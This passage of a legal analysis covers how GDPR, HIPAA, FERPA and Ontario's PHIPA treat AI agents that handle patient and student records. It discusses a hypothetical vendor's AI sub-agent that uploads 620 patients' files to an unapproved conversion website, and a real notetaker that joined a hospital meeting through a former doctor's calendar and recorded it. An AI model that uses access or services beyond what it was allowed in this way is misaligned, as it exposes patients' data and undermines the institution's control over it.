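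This would be hard to defend for medical records. The EDPB wants a period that is reasonable for the type and complexity of the processing, and it expects the controller to see proof of the new company's safeguards. Software can read a certificate or a page of terms in a second, but it can hardly check that fast whether an unknown company does what it promises. The vendor would also need a contract with that company. The GDPR accepts electronic contracts, so the sub-agent could in theory agree to suitable terms online, but few free conversion sites will let a hospital's auditors inspect them.

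The controller also can't authorise a whole category of sub-processors in advance, such as "any reputable file converter in the EU". The EDPB treats such criteria as an addition to a list of named companies, and its 2024 opinion requires the controller to know who each sub-processor is.

A general authorisation can work if the hospital approves the companies before the job and the AI agent chooses only among them. With four approved converters, the sub-agent could use whichever one opens the old scans, and the vendor would not have to give notice because none of the four is new. If none of them can open a scan, the AI agent should set that file aside while the vendor proposes another company as usual. A 30-day delay is acceptable for a few old scans in an archive but not for urgent referrals, so an AI agent that sends referrals would need more approved companies on its list from the start.

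The conversion company's location also matters. If the hospital's instructions do not allow transfers outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the vendor must not use a sub-processor elsewhere. A sub-agent that picks a website by how well it converts files may have no information about where the company's servers are.

It is less certain whether the upload turned the vendor into a controller. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining "the purposes and means" of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The vendor's software chose a new recipient, and the kinds of recipients are among the essential means that the EDPB reserves to the controller. But Article 28(10) mentions purposes and means together, and the purpose was still to finish the hospital's archive, so the vendor probably remained a processor that broke its instructions. It would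 much more clearly be a controller if it used the files to train its own product, because it would then have a purpose of its own.

### Fifty days and then 72 hours

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Sending 620 people's files to an unapproved company fits that definition. Article 33 requires the processor to tell the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of the breach. It also requires the controller to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

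The vendor knew on day 0 and reported on day 50. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for processors, but 50 days is very hard to justify when the controller has three. The EDPB suggests that the contract set a limit in hours. The contract may also have the vendor notify the authority directly, though the controller remains legally responsible for the notification.

The hospital's 72 hours normally start on day 50 and end on day 53. The European authorities take the view, in separate guidelines on breach notification, that a controller is in principle aware once its processor has informed it. An earlier draft of those guidelines would have started the clock when the processor found out. HIPAA applies that harsher rule when the vendor is the hospital's legal agent, but the GDPR has no agency test. A European hospital that ignored its own warning signs could still struggle to claim that it first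 became aware on day 50.

If Article 28(10) made the vendor a controller for the upload, the vendor would have had its own duty to notify the authority within 72 hours, by day 3. The hospital can't safely rely on this theory and wait for the vendor to act. It should notify the authority by day 53 with whatever it knows, since Article 33 allows it to supply the rest in stages.

The deadline is the same whether the breach affects 90 patients or 620. Under Article 34, the hospital must also tell the patients without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A breach that leaves whole medical histories in the hands of an unknown company probably meets that test. A breach of a school's files might too, especially if they include health or disciplinary records.

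In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach, and requiring notification only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It changes nothing until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it and it starts to apply, so a hospital should work to 72 hours unless the current text of Article 33 gives it longer. In the running example, the extra day would move the hospital's deadline from day 53 to day 54, but the patients' main problem would still be the 50 days before the notification period began.

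### When the controller pays for its processor's mistake

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered fines for a processor's conduct in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21). Early in the pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to the coronavirus. The company released the app to the public, but the centre never bought it. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

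The Court held that the centre could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself and had not expressly agreed to the app's public release, unless it had expressly objected before that release. An institution that asks for a system and helps decide its purpose therefore can't avoid responsibility by leaving the paperwork unfinished. A hospital that lets a vendor test an AI agent on real patient files before signing a contract is in a similar position.

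The Court also held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The fine can cover what a processor did on the controller's behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, processed the data in a way incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set, or processed it in a way that nobody could reasonably consider the controller to have agreed to.

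The sub-agent's upload served the hospital's purpose, so the exception for a processor's own purposes does not help the hospital. The other exceptions depend on what the hospital told the vendor. If the contract limited the work to named sub-processors, an upload to an unknown website was incompatible with the arrangements, and the hospital has a good defence. If the contract allowed "any tools needed" and the hospital knew that the AI agent could search the open web, an authority could reasonably conclude that the hospital had accepted this kind of transfer.

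The GDPR gives hospitals nearly the opposite incentive from HIPAA. An American hospital that keeps the right to direct its vendor's work may become liable for the vendor's violations. A European hospital is safer if it gives precise instructions, because a vendor that departs from them is more likely to bear the liability alone. An authority could still fine the hospital for its own failures, such as choosing a vendor that doesn't offer sufficient guarantees of data protection or giving the AI agent access to every file. Each EU country decides whether and to what extent authorities can fine public bodies, such as state hospitals and schools.

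Article 82 sets different rules for compensation. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage the processing causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor broke such duties when it engaged a company without authorisation and when it waited 50 days to report. If the hospital's instructions limited who could receive the data, the vendor also acted against those instructions.

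Either organisation can escape liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This test is stricter than the one for fines, and C-683/21 does not settle how it applies to a processor that disobeys the controller. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court held that a controller can't escape liability merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority. A vendor is a separate company, so the hospital could try to distinguish that case. The hospital would still have to show that it chose the vendor carefully, gave clear instructions and checked that the vendor followed them.

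A patient must prove actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR. The damage need not be financial, and the Court has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify. If the hospital and the vendor are both responsible, each is liable to the patient for the whole amount. If a court awarded €200 to each of the 620 patients, they could collect the full €124,000 from the hospital without having to work out which company's software chose the website. The hospital could then recover the vendor's share, but it would need the vendor's logs to prove how much that is.

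## The Ontario hospital meeting recorded by an AI notetaker

HIPAA, FERPA and the GDPR mostly deal with outsiders that an institution has chosen. In September 2024, an AI notetaker recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital discussing their patients, although the hospital had never approved the software and the person using it no longer worked there. Ontario's health privacy law calls a person who handles records on a hospital's behalf an "agent", and probably nobody responsible for the notetaker was one.

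### How the notetaker joined the meeting

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (file HR24-00691), recounts the events as the hospital reported them. A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for the group that held online hepatology rounds, meetings where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. Hospital policy required a work address. The organiser didn't remove him from the invitation when he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year.

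In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription service that can read a user's calendar and join the video meetings it finds there. On 23 September the notetaker used the link in the old invitation to join the rounds, and recorded them without notice. It then emailed the people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript, which is how the hospital found out. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

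The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, describes the notetaker as the physician's AI agent, which attended rounds he no longer attended. The agent was simple and seems to have followed a fixed routine of joining, transcribing and sharing. It didn't need a login to the hospital's record system, because the doctors read the sensitive information aloud.

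The hospital cancelled the notetaker's invitation and told all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to the five patients who were still alive. It sent a copy of the letter to the estate trustee of one of the two who had died. It knew of no trustee for the other, so it put the letter in that patient's electronic record.

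Control over the notetaker was split. The physician could have disconnected his calendar or closed his account, and the company had designed what the software did once it joined a meeting. The hospital controlled only who could enter the meeting. It could not change the notetaker's settings or delete the recording from the company's computers.

### Who counts as an agent in Ontario

Ontario's *Personal Health Information Protection Act, 2004* places most duties on health information custodians, such as hospitals, pharmacies and practising doctors. It defines an agent as a person who, with a custodian's authorisation, acts for the custodian in handling patient information, and does so for the custodian's purposes rather than their own. An agent need not be an employee, be paid or have the power to bind the custodian.

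"Statutory agent" is a clearer name for this role because Ontario's definition requires authorisation but, unlike the common-law test for agency, doesn't mention control. The role can therefore cover a hospital's nurses, its visiting doctors and an outside company that stores its records. HIPAA, by contrast, divides such people and companies between workforce and business associates.

When a hospital gives patient information to a statutory agent, the Act treats this as the hospital's own use, not as a disclosure. The hospital may let the statutory agent do only what the hospital itself may do and what the statutory agent's duties require. The hospital remains responsible for the information even if the statutory agent ignores these limits. The statutory agent has its own duties, including telling the hospital about any loss or unauthorised use at the first reasonable opportunity.

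The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 325* (2026) applied these rules to a physician still working at a hospital who had opened three patients' records without authority and told other staff about one of them. The hospital accepted that he was its statutory agent, so his viewing the records and telling staff counted as the hospital's own unauthorised use and disclosure.

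The notetaker itself can't be a statutory agent, because only a person can, and the Act's definition of "person" is no more likely than HIPAA's to include software. In any case, the hospital had never authorised it to do anything.

The company behind Otter.ai is a legal person, but it lacked the hospital's authorisation too. It could have become a statutory agent if the hospital had hired it to take notes. In IAPP's *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance*, a regulator explains that a custodian doesn't need patients' express consent to use an AI vendor that it deems its agent. The same recording might then have been lawful. However, a vendor that also used the recordings to improve its own product would be acting for its own purposes, and would not be the hospital's agent for that use.

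The former physician is the hardest case. He was presumably a statutory agent until June 2023 but probably not in September 2024, because he was no longer doing any work for the hospital and any use he had for a summary of the rounds was his own. One could argue that the hospital kept authorising him to attend rounds by leaving him on the invitation, but permission to attend a meeting is not authorisation to act for the hospital.

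### What follows if there was no agent

The hospital still had to take reasonable steps to protect patient information and to tell patients about any unauthorised use or disclosure. It was also responsible for what its actual statutory agents did with that information. The doctors in the meeting were discussing patients while unapproved software recorded them. The organiser had left a former colleague on the invitation, a physician who had started using his personal address while he still worked at the hospital.

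Without a statutory agent to receive the information, the recording may have been a disclosure. In Ontario, to disclose information means to release it or "make the information available" to another person. When a disclosure to someone who isn't a custodian relies on consent, the consent must be express, and nobody had asked the seven patients. The hospital could argue that it disclosed nothing and that an uninvited listener overheard its doctors. A US appeals court accepted a similar argument about a stolen laptop in the M.D. Anderson case. The argument is weaker here because doctors who speak in a meeting make information available to everyone who has joined it.

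The Act's rules on collecting patient information apply mainly to custodians. Other recipients may use information that a custodian has disclosed to them only for the purpose for which the custodian was authorised to disclose it, or to carry out a legal duty. This restriction applies to the company only if the hospital disclosed the discussion to it. If the hospital did so without authority, there was no authorised purpose, and the company could not lawfully train a model on the discussion.

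Ontario also regulates technology suppliers that aren't statutory agents. Under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 329/04* (2004), a company that helps a custodian handle patient information electronically may use the information only as the service requires and may not disclose it. It must also get its employees, and anyone else acting for it, to agree to the same restrictions before they can see the information. This rule would work for onward delegation if the hospital had bought the notetaker. But Otter.ai was serving the physician, so it probably wasn't a supplier to the hospital.

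In practice, access passed from the hospital to the physician, then to the notetaker and the company, through one calendar link. The hospital had set no condition on the link that would stop the physician from sharing it with software. Well-drafted vendor contracts would not have helped, because the hospital had no contract with this vendor.

### What the commissioner's office asked the hospital to do

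An analyst in the commissioner's office replied to the hospital on 27 October 2025, ten months after its report. The first of her eight recommendations was that the hospital ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patient information. The hospital had told the physician to make that request, presumably because he held the account, but he never responded. The analyst wrote that the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have made the request itself. She also asked it to change its breach procedure so that its privacy office would contact companies like Otter.ai immediately.

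The hospital was to remove the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who hadn't confirmed deletion, and follow up with any of them who had received it elsewhere. The analyst recommended an audit of how the hospital ends departing staff's access, including access to calendar invitations. She also wanted the hospital's policy to state more clearly that staff must use approved devices for work, and its AI governance to follow the commissioner's guidance. Its policies and training were to mention that privacy breaches can lead to administrative penalties.

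The most useful recommendation for future meetings was a mandatory lobby, where the host has to admit each participant. The hospital had already set up a firewall to block staff from using Otter.ai on its premises, but that wouldn't have kept out a notetaker working for someone who had left. It had also told staff to check participant lists for AI tools before discussing patients. A lobby makes that check harder to forget, though the host still has to notice an unfamiliar name and refuse entry.

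The hospital had until 27 January 2026 to report on its progress. According to Deeth Williams Wall's *New Guidance Released on Use of AI Scribes by Health Information Custodians*, the commissioner published guidance on AI notetakers the next day. The guidance is for custodians that develop, buy or use such tools, so it is less relevant to a notetaker that joins a meeting through a former employee's calendar.

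### What the letter left undecided

The analyst didn't determine whether Otter.ai had broken the law, still held the recording or had used it for training. She also didn't decide whether the physician was a statutory agent or had broken the Act. She asked the hospital to send the company a request, which is weaker than an order. The physician had confirmed that he removed hospital material from his own accounts and devices, but this didn't show that the company had deleted its copy.

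The commissioner has stronger powers, but must conduct a formal review before using them. The commissioner can then order "any person" whose activities were reviewed to dispose of records that the person collected, used or disclosed in breach of the Act, or to pay an administrative penalty. This wording covers companies and former employees as well as custodians. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had brought a private company into a case before, in October 2024, when the office added a doctor and the clinic he partly owned as respondents. The doctor had searched hospital records for newborn boys so that he could offer the parents circumcisions for their sons.

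The office has reserved the right to reopen the Otter.ai matter if new information emerges, but it must impose any penalty within two years of the day the commissioner first learned of the most recent contravention on which the penalty is based. The hospital reported the recording on 17 December 2024, so the period for any contravention it reported that day ends on 17 December 2026. The limit doesn't apply to an order to delete the recording.

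The Act lets people sue for actual harm only after the commissioner makes a final order or someone is convicted of an offence. The letter of recommendations is neither, so the seven patients can't sue under the Act, though they may have claims under other law.

The analyst also did not comment on the 85 days before the patients heard about the recording. Ontario requires notice at the "first reasonable opportunity" but sets no deadline in days. In Decision 325, the commissioner's office found a delay of about nine months too long, so it is unclear whether almost three months is also too long. Under HIPAA's 60-day limit, the letters would have been late if hospital staff had learned of the recording within three weeks of the meeting.

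### The clerk who had to pay $2,000

A second Ontario case shows how much easier it is to sanction a person. *Ontario IPC Levies Second AMP Under PHIPA for Snooping in Health Records* (Hart and Toma, 2026) describes a nurse at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario who seemed to know details of her stepchild's care, although she wasn't the child's legal guardian. The hospital checked who had opened the child's record and found that a clerk who worked with the nurse had done so. Further audits showed that the clerk had opened the records of 436 patients without authority between 1 March and 23 September 2024.

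On 23 April 2026 the commissioner's office ordered her to pay $2,000 (Canadian). The hospital had also dismissed her. *Another Administrative Monetary Penalty Under Ontario’s PHIPA Issued* (Bettio, 2026) reports that the hospital found no evidence that she had copied, kept or disclosed what she read.

The clerk was the hospital's statutory agent, so the Act limited what she could do with patient information. Torkin Manes' *IPC Imposes Second Monetary Penalty Under Ontario’s Health Privacy Law* explains that the commissioner's office considered her training, her repeated violations and her limited accountability during the investigation. The hospital had restricted access by role, trained its staff every year and put alerts on high-risk records. The office found those safeguards reasonable and attributed the breach to the clerk's deliberate disregard of her duties.

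This reasoning would be hard to apply to the notetaker, because the physician may not have realised that it would join a meeting he had stopped attending. The hospital privacy training he completed in 2021 and 2022 didn't cover AI tools. Prosecuting him would be harder still, since the offence of unlawfully collecting, using or disclosing patient information requires the person to act wilfully. An administrative penalty doesn't require wilfulness, so the commissioner could in principle penalise carelessness, but would still have to identify a rule that the physician or the company had broken.

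Ontario's reporting rules also refer to what a person knew. A hospital must notify the commissioner if someone used or disclosed information without authority and "knew or ought to have known" that they had none. The clerk's snooping fits this description well. For the notetaker, the hospital would have to ask what the physician should have known about his own software, or rely on another ground for reporting, such as the information's sensitivity.

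The hospital's logs made it possible to trace the access to the clerk and count the 436 patients affected. Ontario has passed a further requirement for electronic audit logs, which is not yet in force. It covers access to records, so it wouldn't capture what doctors say in a video meeting. The hospital in the Otter.ai case could tell the commissioner only that, to the best of its knowledge, the notetaker had used no other hospital invitation in the physician's calendar. If the software had sent its summary only to the physician, the hospital might never have learned of the recording.

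## Agents that act for the patient or student instead of the institution

The Ontario notetaker acted for a physician who had left the hospital. Patients and students can also use AI agents to collect records, and their claim is much stronger than the physician's because the records are about them.

Suppose one of the 620 patients in the running example asks an AI agent to log in to the hospital's patient portal, download her whole file and put it in order. Her agent could run on the same model as the hospital's and even come from the same vendor. Under HIPAA, the vendor is a business associate when it handles records on the hospital's behalf, but not when it works for the patient. Under HHS's guidance for app developers, a company whose health app a patient picks for herself is not a business associate either, even if the hospital and the company connect their systems at her request. The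 company does become one if the hospital hires it to offer the app to its patients.

A student's AI agent falls outside FERPA's school official exception for a similar reason. The company behind the agent works for the student instead of the school, and the school doesn't control how the company uses the records. Institutions didn't choose these agents and can't decide which tools they have, so the main dispute is whether institutions may keep them out.

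### When keeping an AI agent out is information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans "information blocking" by health care providers, developers of certified health record software and the networks that exchange records. They may not do anything likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information unless another law requires it or the regulations make an exception. ONC's *Where are we and where do we go from here?* (2026), a presentation by the HHS office for health IT, gives the regulatory definition of interference as "to prevent, materially discourage, or otherwise inhibit".

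Developers and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Hospitals can lose Medicare payments, but only if they knew their conduct was unreasonable. A hospital with an old filter that blocks automated logins may therefore not risk losing payments until a patient complains that the filter locked out her AI agent.

In December 2025 ONC published an FAQ on automation technologies that named agentic AI as an example. According to the FAQ, interfering with such technology's access to health information "could implicate the information blocking regulations", because the definition of information blocking doesn't depend on how someone seeks access. An FAQ only explains existing law, and "could" leaves room for the exceptions. ONC also describes delaying a patient-authorised app as interference when the hospital's interface can already support the app. ONC once proposed writing descriptions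 like this into the regulations but withdrew the proposal in December 2025.

The same month, ONC proposed a broader set of changes known as HTI-5. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, explains that the definitions of "access" and "use" would expressly include automated means, among them "autonomous AI systems". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the information blocking changes to ONC's view that some companies were misusing the exceptions to hold back competitors, and to the growing use of AI in health software. HHS said that the proposals would help it enforce the rules.

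There is a fair case for naming AI in the definitions, because otherwise a hospital could argue that it has blocked only a piece of software and that the patient can still log in herself. That is little help to someone who uses an AI agent because she is too ill to spend hours on a portal.

Hospitals also have reasonable objections to the proposed wording, which covers AI systems in general, whether they work for a patient, an insurer or a company that collects data in bulk. HIPAA would still limit what each could receive, but a hospital that refused one access might have to show that its refusal fits an exception. The security exception covers a restriction only if it addresses a specific risk and the hospital applies it consistently. A limit on how many requests any program may send per minute could qualify, but a refusal based on general distrust of AI agents probably would not.

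HTI-5 would also have narrowed some of the grounds for refusal, as the title of McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* indicates. One of these grounds currently lets a hospital refuse a third party that wants to modify records. Removing it would matter mainly for AI agents that could edit records, such as a list of allergies, rather than only read them.

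None of these information blocking changes has become law. ONC released the HTI-5 final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revises seven others, but delays decisions on information blocking. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. The definitions still don't mention AI, and the FAQ remains ONC's main statement on the subject.

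A hospital that objects to software using its patient portal may be able to provide records another way. Under ONC's manner exception, a hospital that is technically unable to provide records in the way requested, or can't agree terms with the requester, must provide them in an alternative way without unnecessary delay. The requester specifies the certified technology or standard, and the hospital may not "presume or dictate" it. The patient's AI agent could then use the interface that certified record systems provide for apps instead of logging in with her password.

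### What protects the file after the patient's AI agent has it

HHS called an app of this kind a "personal health application" in the 2021 proposal that led to the Privacy Rule changes of 19 November 2026. It defined the term as an electronic application that people use to get health information about themselves, where that information is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for them. An application run primarily for a hospital or for the app's developer didn't qualify. Companies should check the definition in the final rule, because an AI agent that also feeds its maker's research might or might not count as "primarily" for the patient. Hospitals have until July 2027 to comply.

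HIPAA does not apply to records held by a company whose app works only for the patient. HHS has told hospitals that they aren't liable for what such an app does with the records, and that they may not refuse to send records merely because they worry about how the app will use them. ONC lets hospitals warn patients about an app's privacy practices if the warning is accurate and fair. The patient then decides whether to share the records, though few people would read the app's privacy policy to the end.

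The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, covers part of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. A personal health record is an electronic record of someone's health information that has the technical capacity to draw on several sources and is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for that person. An AI agent that collects a patient's files from three hospitals and keeps them in its memory fits this definition well. A general office assistant that once summarised a blood test fits it less clearly.

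Suppose the patient's AI agent can't open an old scan and uploads her file to the same conversion service that the hospital's sub-agent used. The FTC rule treats an unauthorised disclosure by the company itself as a breach, even if no one hacked it. In 2023 the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies and never notifying the users. The vendor could reply that the patient authorised the upload by asking for a readable file, but that reply is weak if no one told her that the agent might send her medical history to an outside service.

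The vendor must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. The notice must identify any third party that acquired the information, if the vendor knows who it was. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the vendor must notify the FTC when it notifies the patients, and it must also notify the media in any state where 500 or more of them live. A company that provides services to the vendor and handles the records, as the model provider does, must notify the vendor.

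If a breach is discovered on day 0, the vendor must tell its customers by day 60, whereas the hospital could have until day 110. The patient's own vendor has no hospital to report to first, so she may hear sooner. But HIPAA would have required the vendor to sign a contract with the model provider and limit its use of the records. The FTC rule mainly covers notification, so before a breach she depends on the vendor's promises, state law and the FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

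European law leaves a smaller gap. The GDPR exempts people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes, so the patient needs no legal basis for organising her own file. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the AI agent, which remains a controller or a processor with the GDPR's security duties, whoever chose the agent.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

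A patient can let her AI agent use her portal account, but the hospital that runs the portal may object. The leading American case on this conflict, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon.com through a user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to attach a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

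Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission made no difference under this reasoning.

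The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court threw out the order on 4 August.

The appeals court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person accessing Amazon was therefore the user. The court did not decide that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal.

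The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject that reading.

The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. An AI agent that keeps running after the patient closes her laptop must run elsewhere, often on its maker's servers. If those servers contact the hospital's portal directly, the maker may well be the one accessing it. The same court had earlier held a company liable, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The Perplexity judges distinguished that decision, which had mostly assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers, but they didn't overrule it.

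The court expressly left open tort claims and Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important ruling under the hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks where a ruling that clears Perplexity leaves its users. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also have broken its terms.

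Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how the assistant reaches Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact on which Perplexity won.

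Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, a day earlier. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. A shop can generally block software this way, but a hospital that blocked its patients' agents would have to justify doing so under the information blocking rules.

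### A student who shares her login

No equivalent of the information blocking rules applies to student records. FERPA gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to inspect the records, but it allows the school up to 45 days and doesn't let them choose how they see them. A college could show a student her file in an office and still refuse to give her AI agent access to its systems.

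Suppose a college student gives an AI agent her password to the learning system so that it can track her grades and deadlines. FERPA restricts what the college discloses, but the student may show her own grades to anyone. If she asked the college to send them directly to the AI company, the college would need her signed consent. When the agent logs in with her password, the company gets the same information without a signed consent form.

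The college must check who receives its records, and a password is weak evidence of identity if students share it. But under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a student whose browser runs the AI agent is still the person logging in, and the agent is her tool. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to FERPA, and it would be harder to apply to an agent that logs in from a company's servers.

The same reasoning makes the student responsible for the login. If the college bans shared passwords or automated use, it can suspend her account or discipline her. A hacking charge is much less likely to succeed. In *Van Buren v. United States*, as Ropes & Gray summarises it, the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted areas for an improper purpose. An AI agent that opens only the student's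 usual pages does not enter an off-limits area.

A learning system also shows a student other people's information, including class discussions, group projects and comments on classmates' drafts. Her AI agent could copy a whole term of this material to a company's servers in an evening, but she can't give permission on her classmates' behalf. A patient portal contains much less information about other people, since most of the file concerns one patient.

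The login probably also lets the AI agent submit work. A student's right to see a quiz doesn't entitle her to have another person take it, or to have software take it without the teacher's permission. The college therefore has good reason to treat reading and submitting differently. It could let AI agents read deadlines and grades through a separate connection while requiring students to take quizzes themselves.

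### The argument for a right to delegate

Current law largely lets whoever writes a service's terms decide whether people may use it through an AI agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues for a strong presumption that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. Its main reason is that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own. For example, a surrogate who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient. The paper likewise treats an AI agent as more like the user's choice of browser than a new visitor.

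One objection is that websites already stop people from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. This is true of the software but much less clearly true of the company behind it, which may earn fees and learn from what the agent reads. The comparison with a medical surrogate has a similar weakness, because a surrogate is a person who owes duties to the patient and whom a court can replace.

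The presumption comes with conditions. AI agents would have to identify themselves and show that someone had authorised them, and websites would have to disclose what they block. A restriction would have to address a concrete risk, use the least restrictive means that works, and do more good than harm. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties are legitimate reasons, while keeping customers locked in is not. On server load, platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an AI agent answering one request may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user.

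*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets out the security objection to a right to delegate, using an economic model with a user, an AI agent provider and a platform. Each invests before knowing how the three will divide the gains. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can wait until the others have adapted their work to its system and then demand a larger share. The user and the provider expect this and invest too little. Giving the user an absolute right to delegate reduces that problem, but the provider then spends too little on safety because it bears only part of the loss when an agent leaks data or overloads a system. The rest falls on the platform and on people who never used the agent.

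Their compromise is "certified delegation". A platform could not refuse an AI agent merely for being automated if the agent met checkable standards, including clear authorisation that the user can cancel, records of the agent's actions and limits on the data it collects. An agent that didn't meet them would have no protection. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate how this could work better than either extreme, but they use assumed values and don't estimate the outcome of any real dispute. The result also depends on the setting, and there is more reason for platform control where identity or other people's privacy is at stake.

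The presumption is most convincing for the patient, who has a legal right to the file and is its main subject. If someone hijacks her AI agent with a hidden instruction, the damage is usually limited to her own records, whereas the clerk's login could expose every patient in the hospital. A hospital could reasonably require her agent to identify itself and use a connection she can cancel, instead of her password. A college has stronger grounds for restrictions, but these concern classmates' posts and graded work and hardly justify keeping an AI agent away from a list of deadlines.

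## Access tokens and sub-agents: what the technical record of delegation shows

If a patient can cut off her AI agent's access without changing her password, the connection probably uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. Hospitals and schools can also use OAuth for their vendors' AI agents. It produces a record of which software had access, to what and until when. After a leak, that record may be the best evidence an institution has, though it leaves out some facts that matter under the law.

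### How software gets access through OAuth

Suppose the hospital in the running example wants to connect the vendor's AI agent to its record system. The vendor's software sends the clerk to the hospital's authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. The server shows her the access the software is requesting. She logs in there, so the vendor never sees her password, and approves the request.

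The server then issues a token that records her consent, its scope and its duration (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). The scope is a list of permissions, such as reading discharged patients' files. The token may expire after a minute or an hour. The AI agent attaches it to every request, and before returning a file, the record system checks that the token is genuine, still valid and broad enough to cover the request.

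The token's scope limits what the AI agent may do for the clerk, but it doesn't determine what the clerk herself may do. If she has no right to open psychiatric notes, the record system should also refuse them to the agent, however broad the token's scope is.

Each service defines its own scopes, and some offer only broad ones. If a record system's only permission is "read records", no token can confine an AI agent to the files of 620 people. A token's expiry time can also be misleading, because some software receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens while the user is away. An AI agent whose access tokens last an hour may therefore have access for months.

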